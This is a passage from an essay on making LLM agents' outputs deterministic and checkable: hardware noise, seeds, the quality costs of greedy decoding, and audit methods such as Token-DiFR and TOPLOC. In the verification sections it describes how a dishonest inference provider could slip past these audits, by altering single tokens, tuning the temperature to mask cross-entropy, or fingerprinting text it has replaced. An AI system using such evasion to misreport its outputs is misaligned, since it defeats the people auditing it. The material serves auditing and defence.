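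Token probabilities show the same pattern. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Numerical noise noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.125, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.03, while a probability of 0.99 changes by about 0.001.

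The purchasing agent from the earlier example had logits of 2.0 for "accept" and 1.5 for "decline", a gap of 0.5. In the small Qwen model running in BF16, 99.9 percent of the changes in the gap were at most 0.375, so with that much noise the agent would almost always give the same greedy answer. But if the supplier worsens its offer until the gap is 0.05, traffic on the server could determine whether the agent accepts. The gap needed for a stable answer depends on the model. Chu and colleagues saw individual logits move by as much as 0.9 in one model and 4.2 in another.

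A fixed seed changes the logit gap at which a tiny rounding difference can reverse the agent's decision. With the seed from the earlier example and a temperature of 1, this happens when "accept" leads by 1.1, which corresponds to a softmax probability of 75 percent. A counterpart who looked only at the probabilities would wrongly think this decision fairly safe. The risk depends on the gap between the scores after the noise is added.

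If an agent reasons for 5,000 tokens before it answers, a near-tie between tokens early on can also lead it into a different argument, which may end with a large gap in favour of the opposite action. A large gap at the end of one run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will choose the same action. It is safer to run the agent under several batch sizes and check whether the action stays the same.

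### Ways to make the output repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they use one configuration throughout, even when another would be faster. For attention, the operation in which the model draws on earlier tokens, they have to cut the text into pieces of a fixed size. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than sometimes four equal pieces and sometimes two. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds without these kernels, 55 seconds with an initial version of them and 42 seconds with a later version.

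SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels. In one of LMSYS's tests, 50 trials produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode. The developers recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging because it was slower. It also slows down requests that don't need it, since all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the eleven needed deterministic output.

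Their own system, LLM-42, applies the extra work only to requests that need it:

1. Generate a stretch of tokens, such as 64, with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. Process the same stretch again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. Release the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, keep the token from the second pass, discard everything after it and continue from there.

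The second pass is fast because the GPU can check many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one by one. The pass also replaces the model's stored intermediate results, which could otherwise carry rounding differences into later tokens.

Chu and colleagues' MarginGate saves more work by checking only tokens where the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, checking fewer than one token in five was enough to make every tested output match. But the operator has to find the threshold by experiment, and a single missed change can alter the rest of a reply. On the distilled DeepSeek model, MarginGate had to check half the tokens and was slower than checking all of them.

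Large models are also often split across several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum and the system then combines the parts, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels don't fix this. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, these kernels reduced the average number of different outputs from 12 to about 8. The researchers reduced it to one by arranging every sum as a fixed tree. With eight parts, the system always adds the first to the second, the third to the fourth and so on, then adds the results in pairs until one remains. Two GPUs with four parts each therefore perform the same additions as four GPUs with two parts each.

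Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead changed the model. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two logits fell below a target. They set the target at twice a noise level close to the largest they had measured. The share of diverging answers fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. The remaining divergences happened at gaps as wide as before, because training made near-ties rarer but didn't change the hardware noise. The benefit disappeared on tasks unlike the training data. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger ones.

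| Remedy | Measured cost | What can still change the text |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average | GPU type, or using more than two GPUs |
| LLM-42 | 2% lower throughput when one request in eleven needs it | GPU type |
| MarginGate, on Llama 3.1 8B | 29% more time, against 65% for checking every token | A change at a gap above the threshold |
| Fixed tree of sums with batch-invariant kernels | 22–63% more time | GPU type |
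| Fine-tuning for wider gaps | No slowdown, but 1.3–2.9 points of accuracy | Batch size, though less often |

The tests used different models and hardware, so their overheads are only roughly comparable. The overhead may also fall as the engineering improves. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

### Changing inputs in agent runs

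An agent's input can change without anyone editing the prompt, and then even perfectly repeatable arithmetic can give a different output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from tests comparing GPUs. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, the new date caused mismatched outputs on up to 37.6 percent of prompts. A counterpart who simulates such an agent on Monday may therefore mispredict what it does on Tuesday.

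Besides retrieved pages and tool results, Hydari and Iqbal point to the agent's memory and to timing as reasons outputs can differ. If a price lookup takes too long, the software may retry it or use another source, and the agent then continues from different text.

An operator who saves the exact text the model received and the results of its tool calls can replay a run later without calling the tools again. But this doesn't help a counterpart who wants to predict the agent before dealing with it, because the recording doesn't exist yet. For that, the operator would have to freeze the inputs in advance, for example by fixing the date in the prompt and publishing a dated copy of the price list the agent will consult. The agent would then be more predictable but less well informed, which could be expensive if prices change.

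Other agents are the hardest input to hold fixed. Suppose two agents exchange ten messages of 100 tokens each, and each token has a 0.1 percent chance of differing from an earlier run. The conversation then has a 63 percent chance of diverging from that run. Once one agent's wording changes, the other is answering a different message. Making only one agent deterministic halves the number of tokens that could differ, but the chance of divergence is still 39 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that variation in one model can spread through a whole system of agents in this way.

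### What a counterpart can rely on across different hardware

A counterpart can expect an exact match if it copies the agent's setup closely enough. Cankaya found bit-for-bit identical results after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and its kernels, the number of GPUs sharing each layer, and the batch size. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results, so the counterpart doesn't need access to the same machine. But it needs to know the batch size at every step, unless the provider uses batch-invariant kernels.

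Changing the type of GPU usually changes the output. The circuits that multiply matrices add numbers in an order built into the chip, and that order differs between GPU generations. *BlockLock* (2026), a system for reproducible output, therefore limits its guarantee to one deployment at a time and treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment.

Researchers have found two ways around this. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and tested it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues replaced the specialised circuits with basic instructions whose rounding is set by an international standard, and also fixed the order of addition. The matrix multiplications that make up most of the work then gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Other parts of the model,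 including attention, still used ordinary code, so the whole output isn't yet guaranteed to match.

A counterpart with different hardware and neither of these tools shouldn't rely on getting the exact text, especially if the reply is long. It can be reasonably confident of an action that stays the same across several batch sizes and types of GPU. It should treat a near-even decision as unknown, even if it has the right weights, prompt and seed. A counterpart that must act before seeing the reply bears the risk of a wrong prediction, while someone who checks the reply afterwards can allow for small numerical differences.

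The form described earlier, which accepts only a whole-dollar price, reduces that risk. Two sides running the model on different GPUs will probably get the same answer for most prices and different answers only near the highest price the agent accepts. The operator can remove the remaining doubt by publishing the agent's answer to every price and using ordinary software to look up the answers. The commitment then depends on the published list rather than on the model giving the same answers again.

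## What deterministic decoding costs in output quality

Batch-invariant kernels slow a model down but don't make its answers worse. The decoding rule can make them worse, depending on how the operator makes the agent deterministic. A fixed seed keeps the model's probabilities and determines in advance which sample the agent gets. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, and it can produce text that the model would hardly ever sample.

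### Why a random seed leaves average quality unchanged

For a given input, the decoding rule assigns one reply to each seed. If the operator picks a seed at random, each reply is as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling. Keeping the seed for later use or publishing it doesn't change these probabilities, so the expected quality of a single reply is the same whether the seed was drawn last year or for this request.

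This holds only if the seed and the input are chosen independently. If the seed is published, a counterpart can violate this condition by searching for wording that makes the agent respond badly with that seed.

### Bad draws, lost retries and shared mistakes

Suppose a refund agent handles a certain complaint correctly in 80 percent of runs, and 1,000 customers send that same complaint. With a fresh seed for each run, about 800 customers get the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 13. With one fixed seed and repeatable logits, all 1,000 get the same reply, which has an 80 percent chance of being right. The average is still 800, but the standard deviation is 400.

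A shared seed can make mistakes cluster even when requests differ. In the earlier offer example, the seed gave "decline" 1.1 more noise than "accept". Suppose a firm runs 100 purchasing agents on that seed, each facing a different supplier, and "accept" leads by about 0.5 in every case. If the sampler computes its noise from the seed and the token's position, and each agent's decision is its first token, all 100 agents decline and the firm has no stock. With separate seeds, about 62 would have accepted. The effect weakens when the agents reason before deciding, because their decisions then fall at different positions and get different noise.

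An operator can avoid most of this by using a formula to compute each request's seed from a master seed and the request's number. The agents stay deterministic, and a counterpart who knows the formula, the master seed and the request's number can still work out the draw.

Deterministic decoding also makes retries less useful. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 60 percent of attempts and can use a test suite to tell whether it has succeeded. At least one of three independent attempts will succeed 93.6 percent of the time. With a fixed seed and an unchanged prompt, the second and third attempts repeat the first, so the success rate stays at 60 percent. Greedy decoding has the same drawback. Fixing the temperature may also limit what retries can solve. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding more samples at one temperature eventually stops helping,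 while other temperatures solve some of the remaining hard problems.

The operator could publish a list of seeds and a rule for moving to the next one, such as "when the tests fail". The agent could then retry and still be deterministic. This only works where both sides can see what counts as failure, because an agent that moves to the next seed whenever its operator dislikes the deal isn't committed to anything.

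### Looping under greedy decoding

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage under greedy decoding until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this in nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions. They sampled 20 replies per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a reply as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times.

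| Model | Replies that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Models looped less at higher temperatures, and larger models in a family looped less than smaller ones. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on text generated by QwQ-32B. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 percent of its replies, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. A model that learned perfectly from QwQ-32B would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

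Looping also depends on the difficulty of the problem. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its replies to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its replies to the easiest. The Phi-4 models instead looped more often on easier problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated a remark about producing it in plain text. An operator could save many of those runs with software that stops the model once it has answered.

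An agent stuck in a loop is still perfectly predictable, as a commitment requires, but a counterpart who runs a copy will see that no answer is coming.

### How learning errors turn into loops

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first involves a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that in the training text, the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates something earlier the other 30 percent. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step differs from case to case. If the student model can't distinguish the correct step from the other candidates, it does best by dividing the 70 percent equally among them. With five candidates, each gets 14 percent. Restating then has the highest probability, so greedy decoding restates every time, although the teacher did so only 30 percent of the time. Three candidates are enough to cause this, since each would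 get about 23 percent.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model with about 85 million parameters to navigate a graph. A start node leads to a root with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step past the root is easy because each node has only one way forward. At the root, the model has to pick a branch, and it learned that choice badly.

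With greedy decoding, the trained model bounced between the start and the root and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases. Picking a branch blindly would succeed in 20 percent. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the small models after finding a bug.)

The other mechanism can occur without a hard step. In a second version of the task, the training walks chose a branch uniformly at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was the wrong one. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but its small errors persisted, so its top choice was the same on consecutive visits to the root 80 percent of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept following the same one or two branches, and its accuracy was 44 percent. The model's second choice also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, even though greedy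 decoding never takes it, which suggests that the model wasn't simply copying its earlier choices.

Once a loop begins, it tends to strengthen. When the researchers trained a model on data in which one example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model behaved normally at first, but the longer a loop lasted, the more likely the model was to continue it, with the probability rising toward 1.

### What a higher temperature repairs

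In the second version of the graph task, sampling raises accuracy to about 99 percent, and the walks are about as long as the teacher's. When the model has failed to learn a hard step, sampling gets it out of the loop but doesn't teach it the step. Even after Pipis and colleagues added some exploration of wrong branches to the training walks, the model reached the goal only 72 percent of the time at temperature 1, and its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

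The same limit shows up in a real model. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairing twelve letters. When it and its teacher continued from the text just before the final loop using greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations at temperature 0.7 contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50. The student's count rose to 8 at temperature 1.

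Better training can also remove loops without randomness. When the walks in the second task favoured branches they hadn't yet visited, greedy decoding reached the goal every time. The loss of quality from greedy decoding therefore depends on the model and could shrink, though an operator who rents a model has to use it as supplied.

### Google's advice on temperature

The open models in those tests have at most 32 billion parameters, but at least one developer of much larger models gives a similar warning. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0. It says that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for that setting, and that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. It advises developers moving from Gemini 2.5 to remove any low temperature setting they had used to get deterministic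 outputs. Google gives its cloud customers the same advice in a separate prompting guide.

Neither guide includes measurements, so it is unclear how large the effect is or whether it would affect a short decision about a price. Still, Google can test its own model far more thoroughly than its customers can, so an operator would need a good reason to ignore its advice. The advice concerns only the temperature, so an operator who samples at 1.0 with a fixed seed would be following it.

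### How far *Stochastic CHAOS* supports its title

The full title of the paper by Joshi and colleagues includes the claim "Deterministic Inference Kills". Most of the paper's experiments compare one greedy answer with a majority vote over several sampled answers.

One set of experiments covers 17 models and four older language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers rewrote the test items in three ways that should not change the answer, then divided accuracy on the rewritten items by accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, this ratio was 0.75 to 0.84 across the four tasks with greedy decoding, and 0.87 to 0.93 with a vote over ten samples at temperature 0.7. Voting also gave a higher ratio for most of the other models, though Vicuna-7B did slightly better with greedy decoding on one task.

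In another set of tests, open models labelled reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment or sarcasm after seeing a few examples. Most scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower with one greedy answer than with a vote over 16 samples. Voting raised Llama 3 70B's score by at most about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

These comparisons change both the decoding method and the number of attempts, because the sampled condition gets 10 or 16 times as many. Voting alone improves accuracy. If a single sampled answer is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 73 percent. The paper's charts suggest that most of the gain comes from voting, since the gains typically peak at between 8 and 32 samples and collapse when there are very few. A fair test of randomness would compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer.

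The results also call for caution because most of the models are old, one results chart is still labeled "placeholder", and the summary for Llama 3 8B gives a score of 0.80 alongside a range of 0.89 to 0.96. The experiments support a narrower claim, that a single greedy answer can hide what a model would get right in several attempts. They aren't evidence against determinism itself, since a vote over 16 published seeds is also deterministic. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic runs for debugging and regression testing.

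### One greedy answer against one sampled answer

Several papers come closer to the fair test, and their results are mixed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding in all its main experiments and checked two models with sampling at temperature 0.6. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models compressed to two bits per weight, which a counterpart can run with fewer computing resources. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares four temperatures on maths problems.

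| Test | Greedy | Sampled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits | 60.6% | 65.0% | *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, planning puzzles | 95.0% | 97.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 66.7% | 60.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Maths problems with varied prompts | 31.4% | 29.5–32.1% | *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* |

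Greedy decoding reduced output quality most in the compressed Qwen model. The model looped in 28.8 percent of its greedy replies and 18.0 percent of its sampled ones, and its greedy replies were about 40 percent longer on average. A smaller model under the same compression scored only 16 to 17 percent with either method.

The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. Li and colleagues used only 60 items per model, so 95.0 and 97.2 percent differ by little more than one puzzle. The maths comparison had 156 trials at each temperature, and the best setting beat greedy decoding by one correct answer.

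With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in about half of its replies to AIME problems but solved 95 percent of the planning puzzles. An operator therefore can't infer much about one kind of task from a test on another. Greedy decoding may not reduce output quality at all for an agent that decides whether a refund meets a written policy, but it could reduce it a lot for one that plans a month of deliveries before making an offer.

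The effect of temperature on quality can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), two Gemma 4 models performed about equally well on engineering tasks at every temperature from 0 to 1. As the temperature rose, the other models got worse when they answered without reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b improved when it reasoned at greater length. Greedy decoding may therefore be the better choice on quality alone for an agent that answers without reasoning.

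Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked seven reasoning models and one ordinary model to choose the better explanation for each of 160 everyday situations. With greedy decoding, the models scored 82.5 to 89.4 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for people. But greedy decoding also set off some very long loops. For gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation of reasoning tokens across the 160 items was 2,801 with one greedy run per item and 224 when Arthur averaged 25 sampled runs per item, though the averaging probably accounts for part of that gap. These long runs would matter to an operator with a deadline or a token budget even if average accuracy held up.

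### Sampling the reasoning and fixing the decision

An operator might let the agent sample its reasoning, which avoids most loops, and switch to greedy decoding for the final "accept" or "decline". *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a greedy method for reasoning models raised a Qwen model's accuracy on questions about charts by 0.55 to 0.72 percentage points compared with three kinds of sampling. The method's scores varied with the kind of sampling, so presumably part of each reply was still random.

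Using greedy decoding only for the final answer does less for predictability than it seems to. If the agent's sampled reasoning leads to "accept" 70 percent of the time, the agent accepts about 70 percent of the time, however it picks the last word. Li and colleagues used models' internal activity to estimate when the models had settled on an answer, and found that this often happens well before the written reasoning reaches one. Greedy decoding at the final token may therefore have little effect on the answer.

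Sampling the reasoning changes the answer more often on some questions than on others. In Li and colleagues' check, three sampled runs all gave the same answer on 93 percent of the planning puzzles, but on only 75 percent of the maths problems given to Llama. If sampled runs usually agree, a counterpart could predict the agent's decision fairly well by running the agent once. For a near-even decision, the counterpart would also need the seed for the reasoning, and would have to reproduce thousands of tokens without a rounding difference.

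The published price list described earlier avoids this problem without reducing output quality, because the agent can reason at whatever temperature works best before the operator publishes its answers. However, the agent can't take account of anything it learns afterwards.

### Randomness at only some steps

An agent can also mix greedy and random steps within one text. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) describes a rule that picks the top token when the model's confidence falls below a threshold and samples otherwise. The rule improved several sampling methods by up to about 3 percentage points. Small models gained most, and models of up to 32 billion parameters did no worse with the rule than without it.

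In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) favour a filter called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. When the models write stories with the limit at one standard deviation, the filter leaves a single token in at least half of the steps, making those steps greedy in effect. Raising the temperature doesn't change which tokens it keeps. On maths contest problems, six models scored 39.6 percent with this filter at temperature 1 and 40.2 percent at 1.3. With top-p filtering at 1.3, they scored 27.4 percent.

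A high temperature can make an agent fail at every task when a looser filter is used. Roush and colleagues tested coding agents on 100 software issues. At temperature 1, the agents resolved about a third of the issues with each filter tested. At temperature 2, they resolved none with top-p filtering and 51 with top-nσ.

A counterpart still needs the seed under all of these mixed rules, since a single random token early on can change the rest of the text. A published procedure also has to include the order of its operations. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, filters the tokens before applying the temperature, while vLLM and SGLang apply the temperature first. At any temperature other than 1, the same seed and settings can therefore produce different replies depending on the program.

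### Voting over several fixed seeds

Taking a majority vote over several seeded runs keeps the whole process deterministic. The operator publishes, say, nine seeds, runs the agent once with each and takes the majority action. The seeds have to differ, because nine greedy runs or nine runs on one seed would all produce the same action. In *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026), a checking step accepted 64.9 percent of answers when the voting runs used sampling and 56.2 percent when they used greedy decoding.

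Voting improves quality only on questions that the model gets right more often than wrong. If a single run is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27 percent of the time. Voting over nine runs also takes nine times as much computation as a single run, and a counterpart who wants to work out the result in advance has to do all of that computation too.

In return, the agent becomes easier to predict for someone who doesn't know the seeds. The purchasing agent that accepts in 62 percent of runs would accept in 77 percent of nine-seed votes and in more than 99 percent of votes with 101 seeds. As seeds are added, the vote more reliably matches the action the agent chooses most often, which greedy decoding can miss. A rounding difference that flips one run changes the result only if the vote was decided by a single run. With many seeds, the result depends on which ones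 are used only when the agent is almost evenly divided.

Voting therefore suits trust games but is a poor fit for inspections. The auditing agent from the earlier example deters cheating by inspecting 25 percent of the time. Even if the seeds stayed secret, replacing each random decision with a majority vote over nine runs would lower that rate to about 5 percent, far below the 20 percent needed to keep the contractor honest.

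## Checking an agent's output against its declared seed

Others need a way to check whether the provider followed any decoding rule an operator publishes. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator publishes a temperature of 1, the agent accepts the first supplier's offer, and the operator then reveals the seed. A second supplier, who would have received the order if the agent had declined, wants to know whether the seed led to "accept".

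The second supplier could run the agent again and compare the two replies. But rounding differences can make the replies diverge even if the provider was honest. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), a form of replay that tolerates such differences.

### How Token-DiFR scores a token

The verifier needs the declared model, the complete input, the finished reply, the sampling settings and the seed. It then works as follows:

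1. Feed the input and the reply through the model together. The model computes the logits at every position in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.
2. Use the seed to rebuild the Gumbel noise at each position.
3. Multiply the noise by the temperature, add it to the logits and find the token with the highest result. This is the token the seed should have given.
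4. Subtract the result for the token that the provider reported.

If ℓ stands for a token's logit, g for its noise and T for the temperature, the score of a reported token t is:

score(t) = max over all tokens i of (ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ)

In the earlier offer example, the results at temperature 1 were 2.1 for "accept" and 2.7 for "decline", so a provider that reports "decline" scores 0 and one that reports "accept" scores 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6. Greedy decoding has no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. "Accept" would score 0 and "decline" 0.5.

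If the top-k or top-p filter should have removed the reported token, its score is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap these scores so that a few of them don't dominate an average.

The verifier checks each token given the preceding text that the provider actually produced. A single rounding difference therefore causes only one mismatch, whereas in an ordinary rerun it could change everything that follows. This also helps a dishonest provider, which can change one token, let the model generate the rest normally, and leave only one mismatch.

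The verifier also has to know how the provider turns random numbers into tokens. Hugging Face's software, for example, can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and choose the token whose stretch of the line contains it. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for that method, based on how close the number fell to the reported token's stretch. They also sketch, but haven't tested, a check for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or replaces them. That check would require the provider to record how it arrived at each token.

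### What the tests caught

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The reference setup used vLLM on one H200 GPU at temperature 1. To find out how much honest providers vary, they also ran the models on four H200s, one A100 and four A100s, and with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

They then introduced four faults, one at a time: compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens in an 8-bit format (the "FP8 cache"), sampling at temperature 1.1 while declaring 1.0, and using the wrong seed.

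In most of the honest runs, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent still matched, because at most positions one token is so much more likely than the others that the noise doesn't change which one is chosen. A single token is therefore weak evidence of which seed the provider used, so the verifier has to average the scores over a batch.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, when honest providers may use either type of GPU. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch has a higher average score than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

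| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The method detects a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens and 4-bit weights within 300, the latter with an AUC above 0.999. These are short outputs for an agent, so a provider that ignored the declared seed throughout would have little chance of hiding it.

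The temperature fault is much harder to catch when the provider and verifier use different hardware. Raising the temperature to 1.1 increases the noise by a tenth, which changes the chosen token only where the top candidates' scores were already close. On the reference GPU, 99 percent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched at the wrong temperature, compared with 97 percent for an honest run on an A100. An honest provider with different hardware can therefore look worse than a dishonest one with the same hardware as the verifier. When both sides used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the wrong temperature. The fault also matters little in the offer example, where it would lower the agent's chance of accepting from 62 to 61 percent.

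How much variation to accept as honest is partly a choice. With Hugging Face's software, only about 95 percent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched, and the scores differed from the reference by about as much as those from the FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left these runs out of their main comparison. Parties who rely on replay should agree in advance on the software and hardware, or at least on how large a difference they will accept.

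### Why the seed makes cheating harder

A verifier without the seed can compute the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the declared model gave to the reported tokens. It is high when the text contains many tokens to which the model gave low probability. Cross-entropy detected the wrong temperature for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, where the average Token-DiFR score failed.

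A provider can manipulate average cross-entropy by lowering the temperature. A compressed model tends to produce tokens that are less likely under the original model, and a lower temperature offsets this by favoring high-probability tokens. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed Llama model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still worked, because very few texts with the right average also agree with the noise from a particular seed at nearly every token.

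### What activation fingerprints can't show

Another approach checks the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it uses to represent the text so far before it computes the logits for the next token. A provider can save a compressed record of these activations, called a fingerprint, for the verifier to compare with its own.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider saves the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. Rounding disturbs the largest values least, so the verifier can allow for different hardware without accepting a different model. In the paper's tests, the method accepted every honest run across two types of GPU and rejected every run with the wrong model. It also rejected runs with hidden additions to the system prompt, including an instruction to praise tacos in every reply. Ong and colleagues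 warn that slight changes to a prompt or the weights would be harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the activations with a random projection that both sides generate from a shared seed. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither method can verify that the model chose the text. If the purchasing agent's model declines and the operator replaces the reply with "we accept", the provider can still run the declared model over the altered text, save the activations and submit a perfect fingerprint. Ong and colleagues describe a similar trick, where the provider writes the reply with a cheaper model and uses the more expensive one only to compute the fingerprints. They left checks on sampling out of scope. Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR with false alarms limited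 to 1 percent, and it detected a wrong seed about as well as chance, whether it was given one token or sixteen.

Fingerprints are still useful alongside replay because they give strong evidence about the weights and prompt from very little text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a reasoning model on computers outside the project's control, combined TOPLOC fingerprints with separate checks on the sampling.

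### Tests that need only the replies

A customer with neither a seed nor fingerprints can test whether a service's replies look like the declared model's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method in which the customer collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of that model. The test counts how often two replies have the same character or token in the same position. If replies from the same source resemble each other significantly more than replies from different sources, the service and the trusted copy are probably running different models or settings.

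With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 of them. They also criticise the usual practice of auditing with greedy answers to short questions. Such an audit checks only whether the top token is the same at each step, so a service could pass it with quite different probabilities for the other tokens.

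Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one reply per prompt from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. They score every reply by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then find where the service's reply falls among the other 100. Over many prompts, an honest service's replies should be spread evenly from bottom to top. The test sends ordinary prompts, each only once, so a provider can't easily recognise it and treat it differently.

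The test detected hidden prompts designed to break the model's safety rules, and it was better than two alternatives at detecting changes in temperature and top-p. But it almost never detected when a service replaced Gemma or Mistral models with 8-bit versions. The test needs a trusted copy of the model with open weights, and Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it on a provider that knows how it works.

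Both tests compare probabilities, so they can't detect a provider that ignores the declared seed and draws fresh random numbers. This may not matter to Alice in the trust game, because she only needs to know that Bob's agent cooperates 70 percent of the time. It matters more to the second supplier, because its order depended on a single draw.

Honest services can fail these tests too. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged one Mistral service in every trial because the service dropped a space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21 percent. According to *CertClaim* (2026), tests that compare a service with a single reference setup mistake an honest provider's change of deployment for a change of model. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore requires a test to keep its false-alarm rate at or below 10 percent for every honest provider in its evaluation.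 It also notes that a dishonest provider can save money by using a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which leaves most replies unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models but warns that passing doesn't certify a service as faithful.

### How near-ties leave room to cheat

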